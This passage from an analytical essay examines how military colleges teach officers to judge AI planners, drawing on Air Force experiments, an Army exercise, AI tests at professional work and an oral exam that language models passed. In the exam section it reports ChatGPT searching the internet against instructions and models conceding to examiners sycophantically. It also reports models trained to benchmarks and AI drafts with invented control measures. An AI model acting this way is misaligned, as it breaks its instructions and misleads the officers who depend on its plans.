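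The wargame may have taught more than the class did, because the officers had to correct the agent's figures. If they learned the way the Berlin students did, they are now more likely to question an agent's figures, but not much more likely to notice when it has left out a task.

A college with only two hours could use them better by spending twenty minutes on how language models work and where they tend to fail, then giving students a series of short planning problems. Students would answer each problem before seeing the AI planner's answer, which would usually be sound. The instructor would then tell them whether they had been too trusting or too stubborn. The last few problems would have a tight deadline.

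The college could compare this with its present class by giving each version to 16 officers, the size of one staff group. A month later, it could test the officers individually on new plans, some sound and some flawed. An effect as large as the one in Berlin would be clear even in groups that small, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

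## Whether AI planners are good enough to be deferred to

Teaching officers to overrule an AI planner helps only if they do better than the planner when they overrule it. If the planner is nearly always right, or if it fails mainly on problems the staff would also get wrong, more skeptical officers will write worse plans.

### When overruling the planner pays

An invented example shows which numbers matter. Suppose an AI planner's advice is right with probability p. An officer accepts right advice at rate c and rejects wrong advice at rate d. When she rejects the advice, she falls back on her own judgment. On problems the planner gets right, she would be right alone 75 percent of the time. On problems it gets wrong, which are probably harder, she would be right only 40 percent of the time. Her overall accuracy is

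p[c + 0.75(1 − c)] + 0.4(1 − p)d

When the AI planner is right, an officer can succeed by accepting its advice or by rejecting it and finding a right answer herself. Only the second route is open to her when the planner is wrong.

| Officer | Accepts right advice (c) | Rejects wrong advice (d) | Accuracy if planner is right 85% of the time | Accuracy if planner is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
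| Deferring | 95% | 30% | 85.7% | 64.1% |
| Generally skeptical | 80% | 70% | 85.0% | 68.2% |
| Discriminating | 95% | 70% | 88.1% | 70.5% |

The deferring officer scores slightly higher than the skeptic with the better planner but four points lower with the weaker one. The two score the same when the planner is right about 81 percent of the time. The discriminating officer outscores both with either planner. Even the skeptic gains from having a planner, since an officer without one would score about 70 percent on the better planner's problems and 61 percent on the weaker one's.

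The result changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose an officer's own error counts as a loss of 1, an accepted planner error counts as a loss of 5, and the planner is right 85 percent of the time. The deferring officer accepts a wrong plan in 10.5 percent of cases (0.15 × 0.7), for an expected loss of 0.53, and her own mistakes raise the total to 0.56. The skeptic makes more mistakes of her own but accepts a wrong plan in only 4.5 percent of cases, so her total expected loss is 0.33. Her expected loss would remain lower until the planner was right about 98 percent of the time.

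An AI planner's errors are not obviously more harmful than a human's. A bridge that can't carry trucks stops a convoy whether a person or a model chose the route. But many headquarters may use the same model and repeat its mistake, and an error in a cleanly written plan may go unnoticed for longer. On the other hand, the example leaves out the time a skeptic spends redoing sound plans.

### The Air Force's planning experiments

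To apply this reasoning to real AI planners, a college would need to know how often they are right and how well officers do on the same problems. The closest published figures come from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), which compare software from several companies with military staffs on short tactical problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target.

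Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that in the second experiment, staffs took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, and a general involved in the experiment said the errors were subtle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports, for example, that the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather.

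The U.S. Department of War reported that the software was about as accurate as the human staffs. It also reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At about 300 solutions per problem, an officer who spent one minute on each would need about five hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem. If 70 percent were valid, she would have to find the 90 or so that were not.

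The 70 percent figure was one tool's score, and the department said that a single change to the tool's algorithm would have raised the score above 90 percent. That change could have decided which kind of officer did better. If officers working alone are right 70 percent of the time on every problem, and accept and reject advice at the rates in the table, the skeptic would score 80.5 percent before the change and the deferring officer 75.3. With the tool at 90 percent, the skeptic would score 89.5 and the deferring officer 90.8. An update could therefore make a habit that suited the tool slightly wrong for it, and the officer might not know that the tool had been updated.

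The third experiment, in autumn 2025, produced the most favorable result for AI. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for plans by American, Canadian and British personnel, who spent about 19 minutes on theirs. An officer who routinely overruled that tool on those problems would have made the plans worse.

But much about the experiment favored the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, explains that the organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, which people forgot under pressure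 but the software retained. The company with the winning tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them, but data on an enemy seldom arrives in that condition.

The published accounts give a score only for the best tool, and they omit how many plans the judges graded and whether the judges knew which ones came from a machine. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, so organizers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account. The software had mishandled weather in the second experiment, and a score of 97 percent in this simulation is weak evidence that the developers had fixed the problem.

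Ohlund himself said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan. Some participants' trust grew anyway. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen told Henley that she began as a skeptic and came to trust the system after seeing outputs that were "about 80% solutions". Such a plan is a useful starting point for a staff with time to finish it, but a staff with two minutes may send it out as it is.

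Newer experiments have so far added little evidence about quality. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that a two-week trial in May 2026 again made decisions faster, but the organizers were still analyzing the data. Henley's account of the latest DASH, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no accuracy figures either. In it, Ohlund says the series is moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be much closer to a staff college's problems, but judges will find them harder to score as valid or invalid.

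### A brigade that wrote its own courses of action

An Army brigade that used AI throughout a major exercise did not use it for the task on which the Air Force's tools did so well. In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division fought a simulated enemy at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how the brigade used AI to extract tasks from the division's order, generate hard questions for planning meetings, and turn a 20-minute spoken explanation of the plan into a draft brigade order in half an hour.

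The officers also report that the AI misnamed units, reversed phase lines (map lines that commanders use to coordinate an advance), invented control measures that sounded real, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. Section chiefs caught these errors because they treated the output as unchecked. As at Fort Leavenworth, nobody could count the errors the chiefs missed.

The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, says in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so are poor at developing courses of action. The two services used different tools, which may explain why this seems to contradict the Air Force's results. Bell's staff had language models loaded with doctrine, while the Air Force's contractors built software for particular problems, such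 as routing aircraft. The brigade also never had AI write courses of action during the exercise, so its experience can't show how good they would have been.

Bell's account also suggests that too much skepticism would have done harm. AI helped the battalions finish their plans 72 hours early, which left them time to rehearse and build obstacles, and their defense held. An officer who refused all AI drafts because some contained reversed phase lines would have lost those three days.

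### Work that is hard to grade

Tests of AI at professional work are also relevant, because a campaign plan has more in common with a consultant's report than with a choice of missile. Epoch AI, a research group, gave leading models tasks from its own employees' jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

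A month later Epoch tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Hong and colleagues write that models can do better on benchmarks than at real work because benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to the test. A headquarters that chose its AI planner by benchmark scores could therefore expect too much of it.

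These scores can't stand in for p in the formula, because they measure the share of a task's requirements that a model meets, not how often its answer is right. A model that meets 65 percent of the requirements may have produced a good draft every time, or left out something essential every time. The same is true of the 62 percent that the best model scored on the mission analyses in *MA-Bench*, where the missing 38 percent could include the bridge that the division needs to get its trucks out of the port.

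The kinds of error are also changing. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, judges that Fable 5.2 is close to matching human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) adds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple mistakes. If AI planners develop in the same way, instructors will see fewer reversed phase lines and invented names. The planners will be more accurate overall, but an ordinary section chief may be able to catch a smaller share of their errors.

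### Four models take the oral examination

The Army War College has tested AI on strategy by giving it the oral comprehensive exam that resident students take after their core courses. Students know the 12 possible opening questions beforehand, and examiners who haven't taught them choose three. For each question, the student makes a few notes, speaks for five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for about ten. Students must combine ideas from at least two courses and support them with historical or current examples, without using books. The examiners grade how well students integrate the courses, think strategically and communicate, and students need at least a B in each area to pass.

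*Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes a pilot called MilBench, in which three panels asked each of four models two or three of these questions in February and March 2026. The models answered by voice, without course materials, and all four passed. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 3.98, ChatGPT 5.2 and Grok 4.2 each averaged 3.38, and Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.28.

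Boyce and colleagues passed the models by a slightly more lenient standard than students face. ChatGPT's lowest grade in a single category was a B-minus, which would fail a student if the panel let it stand, but the models were judged by their combined grades. ChatGPT also searched the internet against instructions and cited an obsolete system for acquiring weapons as current. Gemini's voice and answers deteriorated after 10 to 15 minutes, although some of this may have been a fault in its voice mode that would not affect a planner working in text.

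Only eight examiners took part, and all of them knew they were questioning machines. Their opinions of AI may have influenced the grades they gave. Frequent users rated the models below average, while an examiner who used AI only occasionally found that the models exceeded expectations. One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range and afterwards predicted results from below average to failing. Even so, six of the eight thought the models did at least as well as an average graduating student.

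The college overstated the evidence when it calculated odds of less than one in a thousand that Claude's lead was due to chance. The calculation treats 57 grades (58 according to an endnote in the Boyce and colleagues article) as separate observations, but each examiner gave a model three grades for one performance, and examiners on a panel heard the same answers and discussed them. A cruder method counts each panel once. If the four models were equally good and each panel ranked them at random, the same model would come first on all three panels about one time in 16. Claude was probably the best of the four, but the pilot is too small to establish this firmly. The ranking also would not help a college choose a model now, because all four companies' models change so often.

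### What a machine's retreat is worth

The examiners reported that the models conceded when challenged instead of defending a position. Grok agreed at once when told that its answers were becoming too operational. When an examiner challenged Claude on a planning error, it immediately replied that the examiner was right.

A model should give way when an objection is correct, and the article doesn't record how often the examiners' objections were correct. ChatGPT, according to the article, was also difficult to steer away from an answer once it had settled on one. A model may concede a point in words and still return to the same idea two sentences later. To measure sycophancy properly, examiners would have to challenge right and wrong answers equally firmly and count how often models abandon each.

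An officer who challenges an AI planner may learn almost nothing when it withdraws its answer. Suppose the planner is right 85 percent of the time. When challenged, it withdraws its answer in 95 percent of the cases where it was wrong and in 90 percent of those where it was right. After a withdrawal, the chance that the original answer was right is 0.765 / (0.765 + 0.1425), or 84 percent, down from 85. If the officer drops the plan anyway, she will discard good plans about as readily as bad ones, and her questioning will amount to general skepticism.

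If the planner abandoned only 20 percent of its right answers when questioned, the same reversal would lower the chance that its original answer was right to 54 percent. Questioning is therefore a useful test only if the planner usually keeps its right answers when challenged. Until a staff knows how its own planner behaves, it should check the disputed point against a source outside the conversation, such as a road survey that can show whether the bridge will carry a loaded truck.

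### What oral examinations still protect

MilBench complicates the case for oral exams as AI-free checkpoints, which Woessner favors and Hegseth reportedly wants to make tougher. Such exams are still a good defense against cheating, however well Claude would do on them, because a colonel who explains deterrence theory and applies it to a crisis she didn't expect has learned it.

The exam is less certain evidence of judgment. Boyce and colleagues conclude that it tests whether students grasp strategic frameworks rather than whether they can make consequential decisions. They also say that its follow-up questions test something closer to abduction than ordinary benchmarks do. They treat the results as support for Wilcox and Metcalf's view that AI can't reason abductively, but the models passed, and Claude averaged an A for strategic thinking. These results count against that view if the exam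 tests abduction, and have little bearing on it if the exam mainly tests knowledge.

A test can also measure judgment in people and something else in a machine. A colonel who discusses six theories fluently has probably spent months thinking about them, and has 20 years of experience to test them against. A language model can be equally fluent because its developers trained it on the books. The college could therefore be right that its exam identifies good strategists among officers, even though a model with poor judgment would pass. It would need evidence for that, perhaps from a comparison of students' exam grades with their results in wargames.

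A good grade shows that an officer who will work with an AI planner has roughly the same knowledge the planner can supply, but not that she can notice what it left out. Because the opening questions are public, she may have used AI to prepare her five-minute answers, as one of Lacey's students did. The follow-up questions are harder to prepare for, and the examiners learned the most about the models from them.

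Examiners could use more of that time to test judgment directly. They might give the student a machine's plan that leaves out the bridge and ten minutes to decide whether to recommend it. Later they could object to something she got right and see whether she defends it with reasons or gives in to a senior panel. Boyce and colleagues think that a student who pushes back shows an engagement the models lacked. Pushing back shows this only if she also gives way when the panel is right, so the examiners would need to raise some valid objections too.

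### Fit instead of reliability

Anthony Pfaff of the Army War College thinks that whether AI planners are reliable enough is largely the wrong question. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies enemy vehicles, because someone can later check whether the vehicle was a tank. A plan, however, may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed for reasons unrelated to the planner's reasoning. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who call problems with a right answer puzzles and those without one mysteries. More data helps solve puzzles, but he considers an enemy commander's intentions a mystery.

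Pfaff would judge the people and the machine as one system, by how well it fits the situation. He asks whether the system presents the relevant information clearly, whether it produces plausible explanations that fit the context, and whether it revises them as events unfold. Staffs would repeat these questions in every planning cycle and look for signs that their understanding no longer matched the battlefield. In a longer study, *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) calls the three qualities representational, inferential and adaptive fit.

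He also repeats an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. In the example from the start of this section, a discriminating officer whose planner is wrong 15 percent of the time catches seven errors in ten, so she accepts a bad plan in 4.5 percent of cases. With a new planner that is wrong 5 percent of the time, she would accept as many bad plans if she caught only one error in ten. Even then she would be right more often overall, 94 percent of the time against 88, because she gets so much more good advice. Greater reliability therefore makes the planner more dangerous only if her attention collapses almost completely or if rare errors do far more harm than common ones.

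In the example, increasing the planner's reliability from 60 to 85 percent raises every officer's accuracy by more than 16 points, while replacing the worst of the three officers with the best adds six points with the weaker planner and three with the better one. Pfaff could object that the formula assumes each problem has a right answer, which he denies is true of planning. That objection is strong when a staff is deciding whether to take the port by land or by sea, but much weaker when the plan depends on travel times or fuel, where an hour's error in either can ruin a good idea.

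His own standard is also harder to apply than reliability. He gives no scores or thresholds for fit. A staff that can't tell whether a plan was good will also have trouble telling whether its understanding has improved. Wargames can provide some of the missing feedback, provided the opponent is free to do what the planner didn't predict.

Pfaff's argument is still useful to the colleges, which can't make a company's model more reliable but can change how officers work with it. It also reveals a gap in the Air Force's figures, which compare plans by machines with plans by people but leave out how good the plans were after people like Nguyen had finished the machine's "80% solution".

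## Whether habits learned at school last in headquarters

A staff college course lasts about ten months. Most students then spend years in headquarters where nobody grades how well they check an AI planner's work. There, a lesson about deference to AI has to hold up under deadlines, crowded schedules, superiors who write performance reports, and orders to use more AI. Students face milder versions of these pressures at school, and the way they cope may be the first habit they take with them.

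### Hiding AI use at school

Devine and Graham report that officers secretly use AI for essays and theses. They blame convenience, heavy workloads and a military culture that quietly tolerates small lies, rather than a few dishonest students. They call the cheating increasingly "pervasive", but their evidence is limited to students' admissions and papers with bizarre reasoning and wrong citations. An August 2026 article in Small Wars Journal, which proposes assessing students through conversation instead of essays, cites a study in which 26 percent of students used generative AI daily and 9 percent used it to cheat. At that rate, one or two officers in a staff group of 16 would be cheating, though officers may cheat more or less than other students.

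In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) describe the culture that Devine and Graham have in mind. The two Army War College professors held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders. Many at first denied ever filing a false report. After about twenty minutes they usually began to hint otherwise, and then they gave examples freely.

Units did some of their mandatory training and reported all of it, partly because they lacked the time to do the rest. A 2002 study at the college found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Units could seldom admit that they had skipped any. One captain described how a squad's smartest member would take an online course nine times, once for each soldier, to get the certificates.

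Wong and Gerras attribute false reporting to ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a choice as a moral one. An officer who would never lie to her commander's face may falsely tick a box without much thought, and after hundreds of such boxes she stops noticing. Devine and Graham conclude that pledges about AI use do little good, since a pledge is one more thing to sign. Wong and Gerras's discussions produced vivid examples but did not measure how often officers report falsely, and they took place years before ChatGPT. But a War College study found widespread false reporting in 1970, so the problem is unlikely to have gone away by itself.

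Devine and Graham want schools to have students practice both with and without AI, and to reward skillful use of it with grades or awards. Schools would assign less reading, because overloaded students are more likely to cheat with AI. Students would write essays inside a school AI program that records how the text developed. "AI-proof" assessments would depend on personal experience and applied judgment. For example, students might analyze a crisis as it unfolds and immediately discuss their findings. In "AI-infused" assessments, students would use AI openly, and instructors would grade how well they combined it with their own judgment.

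Live discussion makes an assessment AI-proof. Current models can analyze a breaking crisis, and a student can type in whatever personal context the model lacks, so a written answer to the same question would prove little. For AI-infused assessments, Devine and Graham praise a prototype agent that helped students develop courses of action, then gave them feedback on how well they had exploited its potential. Depending on the rubric, a student might do well by accepting everything the agent proposed. A better rubric would give credit for rejecting bad proposals, but the instructor would have to know which ones were bad.

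A student who hides her AI use isn't necessarily learning to defer to the model. A major who secretly has a model draft her thesis, then checks every source and rewrites half the argument, has broken a rule but used her judgment. A classmate who hands in the draft unread has deferred to the model, and if he gets a good grade, he has also learned that this works. The wrong citations suggest that some students do the same. But instructors catch careless cheats more easily than careful ones, so the papers they notice can't show how many students hand in drafts unread.

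Secrecy about AI use makes good habits harder to learn. A major who hides her use of a model can't ask her instructor why it misjudged the enemy. If she keeps hiding it in a headquarters, her commander won't know which parts of a plan came from a machine. Devine and Graham offer no evidence on whether such students later defer more to AI, and that evidence would be hard to collect because the students conceal their use.

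### What headquarters rewards

Most of the reason to hide AI use disappears after graduation, because the Pentagon wants officers to use it. The AI-first memo calls for managing "adoption rates" as one of the decisive variables of the AI era, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. An officer in a headquarters that tracks adoption has more reason to hide that she didn't check her plan than that AI wrote it.

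Commands could respond by requiring officers to certify that they have reviewed AI output. In Wong and Gerras's discussions, officers took care over reports whose purpose they understood, such as a call to evacuate casualties, and much less care over those that seemed to disappear into the bureaucracy. They could easily come to sign the AI certification with as little care, especially if the AI's plans are usually right.

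Rank makes it even harder to keep checking AI output in headquarters. One officer told Wong and Gerras that for anyone who wants a long career, "your intent is to appease the person above you." A captain who holds up a plan for an hour to check it will certainly delay her commander, but she may not find an error. She also won't have the lighter reading load that Devine and Graham propose for school. She may have learned to check AI output well at a school that gave her time for it, and then stop when she has three plans to review before lunch.

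Officers may also check AI output less without any pressure from above. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If officers behave the same way, each month of using a mostly reliable AI planning tool would weaken the habit of checking they learned at the college.

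False reports can also reach the AI planner. One captain told Wong and Gerras that for months his unit had reported 90 percent of its vehicles ready, although he knew they would break down if ordered to move. Staff officers at the Pentagon said they had learned to distrust such figures. An AI planner that takes the same figure from a database will use it unless someone adds a warning. In the invented division's plan, some of the trucks meant to carry relief supplies out of the port may not run. An officer could catch this if she knew how her army reports its trucks, which a course on language models wouldn't teach her.

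### How long a lesson lasts

The colleges' published accounts of their AI courses don't cover how graduates treat a machine's advice in their next posts. Tracy and Jensen plan to rely on commanders' reports, but a commander under orders to adopt AI may be most pleased with the officer who uses it most. The Berlin experiment tested participants right after training, so it doesn't show whether the habits last.

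Research on other biases is more encouraging. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about errors that matter in intelligence analysis, including anchoring. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, worked better than the videos. They reduced bias by at least 32 percent immediately and at least 24 percent two months later.

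Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested whether such training works when nobody mentions bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students received the training either before or after solving a business case that they didn't know was a test, depending on their class schedules. Those trained first were 29 percent less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed their first hypothesis.

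The effects of a short lesson can therefore outlast the class, at least when students practice and get feedback. But two months is much shorter than an officer's tour in a headquarters, and the students weren't judging a machine's advice while a general waited for the answer.

### The war on Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, shows the conditions graduates may face. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the Air Force, reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which included Anthropic's Claude as one component, combined intelligence from many sources and recommended targets. Maven also did some of an AI planner's work. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role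 in the War on Iran*, it identified the best-placed unit for each strike and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

These figures work out to about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the 38 days. They don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because many people worked at once and may have prepared some targets before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators had very little time to review the intelligence. Speed also protected people. Brennan reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat intelligence to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A crew that stopped to question every warning would have lost that protection.

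On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ. Press reports citing American officials confirm US involvement and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

Outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI call for different lessons. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, relaying a Los Angeles Times report, describes an analyst who noted in 2019 that a site listed as a naval facility had changed. The people choosing targets never saw the note because the computer systems didn't share information. Military databases still listed the site, a school, as a Revolutionary Guard facility, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*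 (2026). An officer who checked a recommendation to strike it against the official database would have found that they matched. To catch the mistake, she would have had to ask how old the entry was or look for recent evidence of children at the site. Military schools can teach that habit, which applies equally to target lists that people compile by hand.

It remains unclear how much AI was to blame. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), though the company has an obvious interest in denying fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites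 a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site, and reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Both could be true, since a person can make the final decision by deferring to the software.

The Pentagon's inquiry should help to settle this, but as of November 26 the Pentagon had not released the findings. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In September, Outlook India reported that the inquiry had found outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting both contributed to the strike.

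Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, but it can't correct old entries in the military's official databases. The flags should catch some errors, but an officer may also assume that someone has checked a target because it has no flag. Most of the warned students in Berlin similarly trusted their aid when it gave no alert.

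None of this isolates the effect of education. Researchers would need to know what the people who reviewed the target had studied, and how people with different schooling handled similar targets under the same pressure. Few of the reviewers can have taken the new courses, since Fort Leavenworth's first AI module was seven months old when the war began and the majors from its November wargame were probably still in class. Records of AI use may also be missing. A military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such records, nobody can count how often officers accepted or overruled a machine's advice. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters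 more than whether a human or a machine decides.

### An experiment that could isolate schooling

The college at Fort Leavenworth already teaches in staff groups of 16, so a college like it could randomly assign each group to one of three courses with equal hours. The first would use AI in every exercise, as Lacey wants. The second would teach planning mostly by hand, with checkpoints like Woessner's. In the third, students would judge a mix of sound and flawed AI plans and then learn which were flawed.

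Six months after graduation, the officers would take a three-hour test in their own headquarters. Each would review 20 short plans, supposedly from a new AI planner, with 15 minutes for each of the first ten and three minutes for each of the rest. Each set of ten would include three flawed plans, one with a wrong figure, one with a misplaced unit and one with a missing task, like the bridge. Half of the plans, chosen at random, would carry a note that the commander already liked them. Researchers would write all the plans beforehand, so changes in real AI planners since the officers left school wouldn't affect the test.

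The researchers would separately count the sound plans each officer accepted and the flawed ones she rejected. They would also grade what she proposed in place of each plan she rejected.

A randomly chosen half of the officers would also take a version of the test at graduation, perhaps as part of the standardized wargames that schools must design by May 2027. If the three courses produced different results at graduation but not six months later, the lessons had faded or work at headquarters had undone them. If the differences lasted when officers had 15 minutes per plan but disappeared when they had three, the officers still knew how to check a plan but couldn't do it fast enough. More teaching about AI wouldn't fix that, but practice under deadlines or a commander who allowed more time might.

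The study would have to be large. By the rule of thumb used earlier for officers' planning skills, detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two courses requires about 100 officers in each (16 / 0.4²). Officers who study together also tend to score alike, so each one adds less information. If a quarter of them miss the later test, leaving 12 per staff group, and 5 percent of the variation in scores comes from differences between groups, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (11 × 0.05), or 1.55, to 155 per course. That requires 13 staff groups for each course, or 624 students in all, more than a whole class at the Army War College.

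Officers who miss the test could also distort the results. The busiest are the most likely to miss it and perhaps the most likely to approve a plan unread, so commanders would have to release them for those three hours. Officers who know they are being tested will also probably check more carefully than usual. The researchers could reduce this problem by getting the officers' consent at school and later including a few flawed plans, unannounced, in a routine exercise. If the first class started in August 2027, it would graduate in mid-2028 and take the later test around the end of that year.
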